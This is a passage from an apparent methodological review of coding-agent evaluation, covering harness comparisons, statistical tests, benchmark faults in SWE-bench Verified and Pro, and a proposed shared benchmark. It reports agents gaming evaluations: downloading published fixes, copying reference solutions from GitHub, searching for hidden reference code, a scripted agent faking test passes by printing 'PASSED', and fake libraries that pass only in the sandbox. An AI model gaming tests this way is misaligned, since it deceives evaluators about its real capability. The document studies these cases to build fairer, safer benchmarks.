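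Liu and Han also calculated how large a difference their data could rule out. On the larger task set, the whole 90% interval lay between −5 and +5 points in eight of the twelve single-model comparisons. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, so the bound there is 2 points. (They settled on the 5-point margin only after the larger set had run, replacing an initial 10, but the intervals do not depend on it.)

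One exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens. In 34 attempts it stopped when a response reached that limit, and all but one of those attempts failed. Responses reached Claude Code's limit in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

Follow-up tests only partly support this explanation. Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146. Adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode raised its success rate on 41 tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%. Both gains could be due to chance.

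With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks over two runs (90% interval 7 to 23). On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. The 14-point difference is the largest among 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, so luck has probably inflated it somewhat.

Costs differed more than success rates, and the differences again depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost only 3% more per attempt than the cheapest with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, and 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in one run and 4.0 times as much in the next. A solved task with that model cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

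Liu and Han trace the costs to the fixed text sent with every call, the history the harness keeps and the number of steps the model takes. The system prompt and tool definitions came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

### Testing a difference task by task

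When two systems attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 391 tasks of the larger set in all three harnesses, and the published totals give this table for two of those harnesses.

| | mini-SWE-agent solved it | mini-SWE-agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code solved it | 361 | 11 |
| Claude Code failed | 3 | 16 |

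Claude Code scored 95.1% and mini-SWE-agent 93.1%. McNemar's test uses only the 14 disagreements. If the harnesses were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the test calculates how often 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3:

2 × [C(14,0) + C(14,1) + C(14,2) + C(14,3)] / 2¹⁴ = 940/16,384 = 0.057.

This p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it does not account for the number of comparisons. Three harnesses make three pairs, and each pair could show a gap by chance. After Liu and Han corrected for this, the p-value was 0.17. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which varies the components of one harness, also uses McNemar's test with a correction for multiple comparisons.

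The 90% interval gives more information than the p-value alone. It runs from +0.4 to +3.9 points, so Claude Code's lead may be real but is probably under 4 points. The calculation should use the difference between the systems on each task, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Treating the two scores as unrelated samples would give the 2-point difference a standard error of about 1.7 points. Pairing the tasks reduces it to about 0.95 points by removing most of the variation in task difficulty.

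McNemar's test assumes that results vary independently across tasks. A change at the model's provider could lower scores across a whole run, and comparing a single pair of runs would not reveal it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in their first runs and 3.4 points apart in their second, where the corrected p-value was 0.024. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

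*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case and concludes that a statistically significant difference between two runs cannot establish that the methods differ. That is a little too strict, because the disagreements between the runs already reflect the randomness of individual attempts. But only reruns can show whether something shifted the results of a whole run.

However, ten runs on 45 tasks provide less information than one run on 450 tasks, because a task that is too hard for a system in one run is likely to be too hard in the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. Averaging each task's results over its runs before calculating the confidence interval over tasks avoids this problem.

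### How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 14%, two runs disagree on about six tasks. All six would have to favor the same system for a significant result, since a split of six to none has a p-value of 0.031 and five to none has 0.063. Liu and Han calculate that such a comparison would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. On 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. For sets of a few hundred tasks or more, a simple approximation is

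detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(f/n).

The 2.8 is 1.96 (for a 5% significance threshold) plus 0.84 (for an 80% chance of detection). With f at 14% and 445 tasks, the formula gives 5.0 points, and the exact calculation gives 5.2. Detecting a 2-point difference at the same flip rate would take about 2,700 tasks, more than five times the number in SWE-bench Verified.

The alternative is to repeat the runs. If two systems' scores each have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, detecting a difference of δ between them with 80% probability takes about 15.7 × σ²/δ² runs of each system. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated this number for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their data.

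| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each run here covers all 500 tasks, so detecting a 1-point difference could require 36,000 attempts across the two systems. The result would apply only to those 500 tasks. A claim about software repair in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

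A team that tests agents on a single task of its own faces even more noise. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each on their machine-learning task. The standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages. With three runs of each, a comparison would put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the harnesses apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Even so, making three attempts and keeping the best rule-abiding program reliably improved the result.

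### Why some studies find large differences

**Short contexts** produce some of the largest effects. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness, both running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The control kept the full conversation and stopped when the conversation outgrew the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The treatment shortened older tool outputs as the window filled, and told the model to change its approach when it kept repeating a failed command.

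| Context window | Control solved | Treatment solved | Only treatment solved | Only control solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 |

A split as uneven as 34 to 5 would occur by chance only two or three times in a million, and three other models also solved more tasks with the treatment in the smallest context window. The advantage disappeared with a large window. In the smallest window, the treatment also processed about twice as many tokens as the control (80.7 million against 37.8 million), because the control often had to stop early. The gain with a small window is real, but it combines better use of the context with more computation.

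**Adapter faults** can cause even larger differences. An adapter connects a harness to a benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the general-purpose harness OpenClaw on 350 repository tasks with a minimal adapter, which left the model to write the patch as text. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. The same harness and model solved 71.2% with an adapter that generated the patch from the edited files. Comparing the 19.3% figure with another harness's score would therefore mostly measure patch formatting.

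Weaker models tend to depend more on the harness. Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses with the full adapter, averaging three runs of each. The best and worst harnesses were 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of three models, and 10.2 points apart with each of the other two. On the 77 digital tasks in *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code, while GPT-6 Sol's pass rates in the same two harnesses differed by 6.5 points.

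One result in *Claw-SWE-Bench* does not fit the conclusion that no harness leads across models. The Hermes Agent harness came first with all three models, each time 1.9 points ahead of OpenClaw. A lead this small is compatible with the bounds from Liu and Han, who tested neither harness.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly examined the effect of model strength by running ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. It is plausible that the lead shrinks as models get stronger, but this drop alone is weak evidence for it. At a flip rate of 13%, each lead from a single pair of runs would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a change of 3.3 points could easily be chance. The DeepSeek models showed no steady decline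 in the lead.

The pattern reversed on the harder tasks in ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The strongest models gained most from the fuller harness. OpenCode scored 8.8 points above mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 points above it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and Han's bounds come from bug repair, apart from two other benchmarks run with one model, so the bounds may not hold for building large programs.

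Hu and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have widened the gap. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mini-SWE-agent lost 11 points on the hard tasks, while the scores of Claude Code and OpenCode changed little.

**Unequal limits and counting** especially affect cost comparisons. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands with two models, running each combination once on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, the harnesses' success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Goose and OpenHands had to stop after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit. This difference explains little of the gap in token use, since most OpenCode runs took fewer than 40 turns.

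Differences in how the harnesses count tokens are a more likely cause. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is hardly enough for the system prompt, the task and the history that a harness normally sends with every call. The paper treats the ratio as robust because Goose reports a total, but that total probably leaves out much of the repeated input.

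Other studies find much smaller ratios. In *ShellBench* (2026), the average cost of a run on everyday tasks ranged from $0.29 to $0.53 across five harnesses. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the widest ratio for one model was about eight, from $12 to $99 for the full set of tasks.

Some large differences cannot be explained in any of these ways. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 ten times in each of two harnesses. It averaged 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other, a gap of nearly 29 points, which is too large to come from variation between runs.

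### Comparing an agent with a single response

An experiment with one harness measures the gain from that harness, which may differ from the gain another could achieve. On FEM-Bench, for example, OpenHands improved on single responses by less than half as much as SimpleAgent did. To support a claim about agents in general, a comparison therefore needs at least two harnesses, including one known to work well with the model.

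Reporting only the best harness biases the result upward. If three harnesses are equally good and each runs once on 45 tasks with a flip rate of 13%, the highest score will be about 3 points above their true success rate on average. One solution is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and compare it with single-pass generation on another. Rerunning the chosen harness on the same tasks would also remove most of the bias.

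Both the agent and the single-pass system need reruns. Single-pass runs are much cheaper to repeat, but repeating only those has limited value. If both scores vary equally from run to run and the agent has run once, even unlimited single-pass runs would reduce the noise in the difference between the scores by only about 30%. Most of the money for reruns should therefore go to the agent.

Applying the same token limit to every harness can also turn differences in token use into differences in success. In the first runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. When Liu and Han counted every attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. Claude Code usually wrote the fewest tokens and mini-SWE-agent the most.

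This calculation cut off runs that had already finished, and an agent given the limit in advance might have submitted sooner. A comparison with single-pass generation should set the limits before the runs begin and test several budgets, since the ranking at a tight limit may not hold at a generous one.

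## Faulty tests, leaked solutions and saturated tasks

Rerunning a benchmark averages out chance but doesn't correct faults in the benchmark. These faults can affect an agent and a single-pass response differently, even when both use the same model. An agent can access files and websites that aren't available in single-pass generation, and the changes it leaves behind can interfere with grading.

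OpenAI no longer supports either of the two benchmarks behind most of the repository results so far. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the tests reject correct solutions and models had learned some of the solutions in training. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

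### Fixes the model remembers

SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, which many model developers use as training data. OpenAI tested for memorization by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID.

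Such questioning shows that a model has stored a fix, but not that it uses the fix in an ordinary run. Some evidence suggests that models do use stored fixes in ordinary runs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1.

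This effect remains even when both sides of a comparison use the same model. A model that has memorized the fix can solve the task in a single response as easily as an agent can, without searching the repository or running anything, so the loop appears to add nothing. But the code an agent reads might also trigger recall where the issue text alone would not. OpenAI's probes do not show which effect is larger, though they found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

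### Fixes an agent can look up

An agent with network access can download a published fix that the model has not memorized. Liu and Han gave their agents web access in early runs and then checked the records. In 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%), the agent fetched the published fix, and in all but two of those it then edited a file. Agents passed 96% of the trials in which they fetched the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. If the trials with a fetched fix would otherwise have passed at the same rate as those without network use, the downloads raised the overall pass rate by about 18 points. This estimate is rough because the two groups may have had different tasks, but it is larger than the gain from most changes in procedure.

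Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials, so web access can also distort a comparison between models. But Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 runs with open network access, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro from Scale AI, which developed the original, and Reflection AI. In earlier runs, an unnamed leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

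Some of the other 114 might have failed on any rerun. But Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Random variation alone would have produced similar numbers in both directions.

Agents can sometimes find leaked solutions even without internet access. The containers for SWE-bench, and later those for SWE-bench Pro, held version histories that included the future fixes. In preliminary runs for the extended FEM-Bench study, agents tried to find the reference code outside the task's workspace, which was not possible in the single-response setting, so Hamdi and colleagues isolated OpenHands from that code.

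An agent can also interfere with the grading. SWE-bench Pro originally ran the hidden tests in the sandbox where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could pass without editing any source code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". In actual runs, agents that could not download a library sometimes built a fake one outside the patch. Their solutions passed in the sandbox but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy.

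Grading in the agent's sandbox can also lower the agent's score. In a side study of three harnesses, agents in 13 trials rebuilt a software module with a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) from the one the grader used, and the grader crashed. A single response produces only a patch, so changes left in a sandbox can't affect its score.

### Tests that reject correct patches

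OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests require details of one specific implementation. For example, a task from the code checker Pylint is to produce diagrams that use type hints, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests check features that the description leaves out. For example, the description of a SymPy task covers only one of the three bugs that the original pull request fixed, but the tests cover all three.

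The audit of SWE-bench Pro combined AI agents with human reviewers. The agents' findings, after a researcher's review, put 27.4% of the tasks down as broken, while a panel of five engineers per flagged task put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. These estimates use different criteria, but all are high. (The research organization Epoch AI once put the share of flawed Verified tasks at 5% to 10%, and now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".)

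Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in both benchmarks. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged a task only if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. Among tasks already known to be sound or overly strict, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

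Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on those tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Loosening a test also lets some wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The true share of wrongly rejected patches is therefore probably below 61%, but the difference between the two rates suggests that many of the rejections were unfair.

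When a test rejects every reasonable patch, both the agent and the single-pass model fail, and the measured gap between them shrinks. If this happened on 23% of tasks, a ten-point advantage on sound tasks would appear as 7.7 points. An agent cannot learn what a hidden test requires by running code, but reading the repository may help because nearby code can suggest the expected name or error message. A single-pass model has that code only if the prompt includes it. Such tests can therefore also give an agent credit for finding conventions that have little to do with the bug.

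Strong models now pass many of these tests anyway. OpenAI's percentage corresponds to 82 flawed tasks, of which at least 74 were among the 492 that Liu and Han could run. Claude Opus 5.5, working offline in Claude Code, failed at most 34 of the 492, so it must have passed at least 40 of the flawed tasks, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. The scores alone don't show whether the model remembered the fixes or guessed the conventions, or whether the faults were less serious than the reviewers thought.

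### Tests that accept wrong patches

Other tests are too weak. One Django task requires changing how the software passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses a text password, so 25 submitted patches passed although they would fail if the password were a number.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong patches that the graders of SWE-bench Lite and Verified had marked as passing. Some had passed because the program that reads the test logs misread tests whose output ran over several lines. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write plausible but wrong patches, and then tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed on Verified. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

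Some of the new tests were too strict. The researchers found tests tied to the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. When they excluded those 53 tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches.

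Two other studies give somewhat higher figures. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found tests that distinguished 29.6% of passing patches from the developers' fix, and the corresponding figure in *SWE-Proof* (2026) is 26.8%. These figures are better read as how often patches behave differently from the developers' fix than as how often they are wrong, since a patch can differ and still be correct if the issue doesn't specify that behavior.

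Weak tests can hide one benefit of an agent's loop. If a single response handles only the example in the issue, while an agent tries other inputs and fixes those too, both patches pass. But agents also write narrow tests, and the patches in the SWE-ABS study came from leaderboard systems, with no single-response condition, so the size of the effect on this comparison is unknown. The effect does differ between systems, since the drop among the top five ranged from 12.0 to 16.6 points.

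Project maintainers may reject a patch even when it passes good tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers from three of the Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The average score under review was 24 points below the test-based score. Reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem.

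This was a hard test for agents because each had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer. The study used only one harness, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not test single-pass generation, so the study does not show whether running and revising code makes a patch more acceptable to maintainers.

METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. By contrast, Aggarwal and Hu's figures imply that about a third of failed patches from the top submissions would pass the loosened tests. The standards differ, because a patch can pass a loosened test and still be unfit to merge. The 27 issues are also a small sample.

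### How much room is left

Claude Opus 5.5's scores of 93.1% to 95.1% in Liu and Han's three harnesses leave little room for improvement. The best of them left 19 of the 391 tasks unsolved, so a better procedure could gain at most 4.9 points. With the 14 disagreements between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a flip rate of 3.6%, the earlier approximation gives a detectable difference of

2.8 × √(0.036/391) ≈ 2.7 points,

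or about 11 tasks. More iteration would have to solve over half of the remaining 19 tasks, and lose almost none of the others, before one pair of runs could reliably show a benefit.

Many of the 19 tasks may have unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved. If the same share applied here, only about three would be sound. That is too few for a significant result, which needs at least six changed outcomes, all in the same direction.

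Repairing the tests removes the unfair failures and most of the remaining room for scores to improve. These are agents' results on SWE-Bench Pro V2, including its 51-task Hard split.

| Model | Solved | Failed, of 642 | Failed on Hard, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 20 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 33 | 21 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 82 | 24 |

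Claude Opus 5 fails only four tasks, so even a perfect score would not be a statistically significant improvement in a single pair of runs.

An agent with a near-perfect score can still far outscore a weak single response. Dan and colleagues did not run single responses, so we don't know how large the agent's lead is on V2. Saturation is a bigger problem when the alternative is also strong, such as an agent that isn't allowed to run code, or several responses with a good selection step. Single responses are also improving. On the harder FEM-Bench tasks, 87.1% of Claude Fable 5.1's single-response runs succeeded, so an agent can score at most 12.9 points higher.

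Weaker models leave more room for improvement, but their results may not carry over to stronger ones. The Hard split also biases the comparison against the agents whose failures were used to select its tasks. A task qualified if at least two of five model families had failed it when run as agents, and some of those failures were bad luck. A single-pass system played no part in the selection, so it doesn't have this disadvantage. New runs of the agents would remove the part of the bias that comes from luck.

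Dan and colleagues argue that a saturated benchmark remains useful for comparing cost and time. If a single response and an agent both solve nearly every task, the cheaper one is the better choice for such tasks, even if the benchmark can't show a difference in their success rates.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it deals with | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Offline runs | Downloaded fixes | Some tasks and tools stop working, and others must copy the same network rules |
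| Fresh tasks | Memorized fixes, until models train on the new ones | The set keeps changing, so scores from different months are not comparable |
| Private tasks | Memorized and downloaded fixes | Outsiders cannot rerun the tasks or check the tests |
| Audited tests | Wrong grades | Each repair makes a new version, to which old scores do not apply |
| Human review | Wrong grades and poor code | Another group of reviewers may decide differently |

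**Offline runs** need more than a prompt telling the agent to stay offline, and Liu and Han enforced the restriction at the network level. They dropped eight tasks whose tests call a public web service, and installed OpenCode's search program in advance because OpenCode normally downloads it on first use. In V2, 32 tasks download something during grading, so Dan and colleagues restore network access after the agent has finished.

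**Fresh tasks** work better for comparing procedures than for a long-running leaderboard. If the agent and the single-pass system attempt the same new tasks in the same month, it matters little that next month's tasks will differ. **Private tasks** require more trust in whoever runs the benchmark. OpenAI favors them, but outside researchers could find many of the faults in Verified and Pro only because the tests were public.

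The work needed to audit a benchmark varies widely. For V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. Overall, the team repaired 391 of the 731 original tasks and discarded 89. When they changed a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve it from the new text. Aggarwal and Hu's method needs only one call to each of two models per task, although rerunning it with the same prompt changed the verdict on 6 of 138 tasks. SWE-ABS strengthens tests for about $5 per improved task. Some benchmarks may need less repair than others. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to audit test quality and kept 461 of the 731 Pro tasks, but 110 of the 113 tasks in another benchmark, DeepSWE.

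An audit can also bias the comparison. One of the two audits behind V2 examined the failures of four agent setups but no single-pass responses. That audit would be less likely to find a task whose description misleads only systems that can't explore the repository, and fixing such a task would affect the single-pass score most.

**Human review** is the hardest to repeat. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a second panel could easily give a different score. Publishing each verdict with its reasons would let others check it, but they would still need reviewers for every new patch.

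## What a shared benchmark would need to include

Most of what a fair comparison between single responses and agents needs already exists, but in separate evaluations. Some run many systems under one grader, some track costs carefully, and some protect their tasks.

### What existing evaluations cover

The broadest is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from a team at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, scientific research, web browsing and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. A developer can enter any agent by wrapping it in one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's software then runs the agent on many machines at once, records every model call and calculates the cost.

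Extra spending often failed to improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it. The abstract says it reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but this count doesn't show that because it includes ties. On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper run matched or beat the most expensive one. The choice of harness had a clearer effect. On a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent beat a general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons.

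Kapoor and colleagues also had language models read the logs, and found that the prompt of one customer-service agent contained examples from the benchmark. This was not apparent from the scores. They discarded the agent's results.

Most entries on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) have only one run, which is a weakness with so few tasks. On HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68% in its two runs. The HAL home page gives only the 68%.

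One part of HAL, the *SciCode* leaderboard, compares agents with something like a single response. It covers 65 research programming problems and ranks a "zero shot" system beside agents, but does not define the term. HAL ran both the *Scicode Zero Shot Agent* and the *Scicode Tool Calling Agent* with nine of the same model settings, for 585 attempts each. The zero-shot system succeeded 22 times at a total cost of $29, and the tool-calling agent succeeded 19 times at a total cost of $804.

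With o4-mini at low effort, one pass of the agent through the benchmark cost as much as 26 passes of the zero-shot system. The agent's cost ignores caching, which might reduce it severalfold. The extra spending brought no visible gain, though a difference of three successes is well within chance. The HAL leaderboard has no entry that draws many zero-shot answers and selects one, so the matched-budget comparison is missing here too. Its team has stopped adding new models and now focuses on measuring reliability.

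The official SWE-bench leaderboards take the opposite approach and fix the harness. The default view of the Verified tasks is now Bash Only, which runs every model in the same mini-SWE-agent environment. Every model therefore runs as an agent, and the board has no single-response entries. It is updated infrequently. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a full run on the models of that time. Vals AI, an evaluation company, used the same harness and tasks for its own SWE-bench leaderboard, which also gives the cost, tokens and time per task. It has since archived the board because scores had saturated, with Claude Opus 5 at 97%.

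The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis is more current. Version 2.1, from November 2026, averages three benchmarks with 322 tasks in total, covering changes to repositories, command-line work and questions about how a codebase behaves. Each agent attempts every task three times. The 132 repository tasks are private, and an attempt at one scores zero if checks find that the agent looked up the published solution. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* explains that the costs cover only charges for model use, not infrastructure, engineering or supervision. The index has had eight versions since May 2026, and all three of its original components have changed, so scores from different months are hard to compare.

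*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can keep extending its own code, which other benchmarks miss. Each of the 36 problems starts from an empty directory and has three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but never the tests. The best of 15 models passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages, and no model solved a whole problem. Runs have a two-hour time limit but no cost limit. The main table gives each model's best run, which inflates scores for the same reason that reporting only the best harness does.

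Two other evaluations make the budget part of the score. *SWE-Effi* (2025) rates agent systems by their effectiveness within a token limit or a time limit. It found a trade-off between effectiveness under the two limits, and a pattern of "expensive failures", in which agents use large amounts of resources on tasks they cannot solve. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* gives agents a single pool of credits for programming contests and deducts from it for generated tokens, local tests and elapsed time.

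LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, has a repair setting alongside ordinary generation. The model receives a failed program and its error, and writes a new version. This tests one step of an agent's loop on short programs, but the model does not choose which tools to use.

| Evaluation | Single-pass track | Repeated sampling with selection | Equal inputs | Budget limits | Cost reporting | Reruns | Protected tasks |
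|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | On SciCode only | No | Same tasks, but each harness has its own prompts and tools | Spending not equalized | Yes, but the boards ignore caching | Mostly one run | Public tasks, encrypted logs |
| SWE-bench Bash Only | No | No | Yes, between models | One setting per model | From Vals AI for the same harness | One score per model | Public tasks |
| Coding Agent Index 2.1 | No | No | Same tasks, with each agent's own harness | Time | Yes, adjusted for typical caching | Three attempts, averaged | Repository tasks private |
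| SlopCodeBench | No | No | Same specifications, with each maker's own harness | Two hours, no cost limit | Per stage | Best run shown | Public problems, tests hidden from agents |
| Extended FEM-Bench | Yes | Pass@3, but no selection step | Same prompts, but only OpenHands is online | Tokens, steps and time for agents | Yes | Five | Public repository, references hidden |

None of these evaluations compares a single response, repeated responses with a realistic selection step, and an agent on the same repository tasks, with the same information and a common budget. The extended FEM-Bench comes closest, but its tasks are self-contained functions and it does not match the budgets. A shared benchmark would make this three-way comparison under those conditions and add reruns and protected tasks.

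### A specification

The following specification combines the remedies for problems that earlier studies ran into. None of the evaluations above meets it in full.

| Element | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Context levels | Run every procedure on the same tasks with the repository alone, with the relevant files named, and with error output added | Naming the right files helped Claude 3 Opus almost as much as an agent did |
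| Grader | Apply every patch to a clean copy of the repository and run the same tests | Agents' changes to their sandboxes both raised and lowered scores |
| Network | Cut off every procedure from the internet during its run | Agents fetched the published fix in 71% of one set of trials |
| Tests | Give all procedures the same visible tests, and grade on separate hidden tests | Studies of repair graded programs on the tests that had guided the repairs |
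| Baselines | Include one response, repeated responses with selection, a fixed pipeline and a minimal agent | OpenHands beat a pipeline while using up to 250 times as many tokens |
| Budgets | Report success over a range of budgets | A tight token limit turned nearly equal harnesses into very unequal ones |
| Cost records | Log each type of token, with dated prices | Ignoring the cache overstated agents' costs sevenfold |
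| Repetition | Rerun every procedure and calculate paired intervals | A rerun changed as many outcomes as a new harness did |
| Task audit | Review failures from every procedure, and keep some tasks private | About 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken |

The context levels separate the effect of search from the other effects of the agent's loop. At the first level, the single-pass system may use a program to search the repository, while the agent does its own searching. At the second, both receive the same files, and the agent may still open others. If a large difference between the two systems at the first level mostly disappeared at the second, that would suggest search caused most of it. Hamdi and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by varying the helper functions they supplied.

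Blocking a list of sites is a weaker safeguard than closing the network connection, because a copy of the repository on another site would still be reachable. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes containers that block five GitHub addresses, and warns that stronger models may find other ways to game the evaluation. Artificial Analysis leaves its agents online and checks for cheating afterwards, using a program that scans the logs and a language model that judges doubtful cases. This suits a ranking of products that people will use online, but it is less suitable for comparing agents with single-pass generation, because an agent could read documentation that a single-pass model cannot fetch.

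A shared benchmark needs an exact rule for choosing among repeated responses, because much of their value depends on that choice. One workable rule is to keep the responses that pass the largest number of visible tests and break ties with tests written by the model that produced the responses. The model calls and machine time used for selection count toward the budget.

The minimal agent could be mini-SWE-agent, whose behavior is well documented, alongside at least one fuller harness. It would also help to include the minimal agent with code execution blocked, so that it can search and revise but not test its work.

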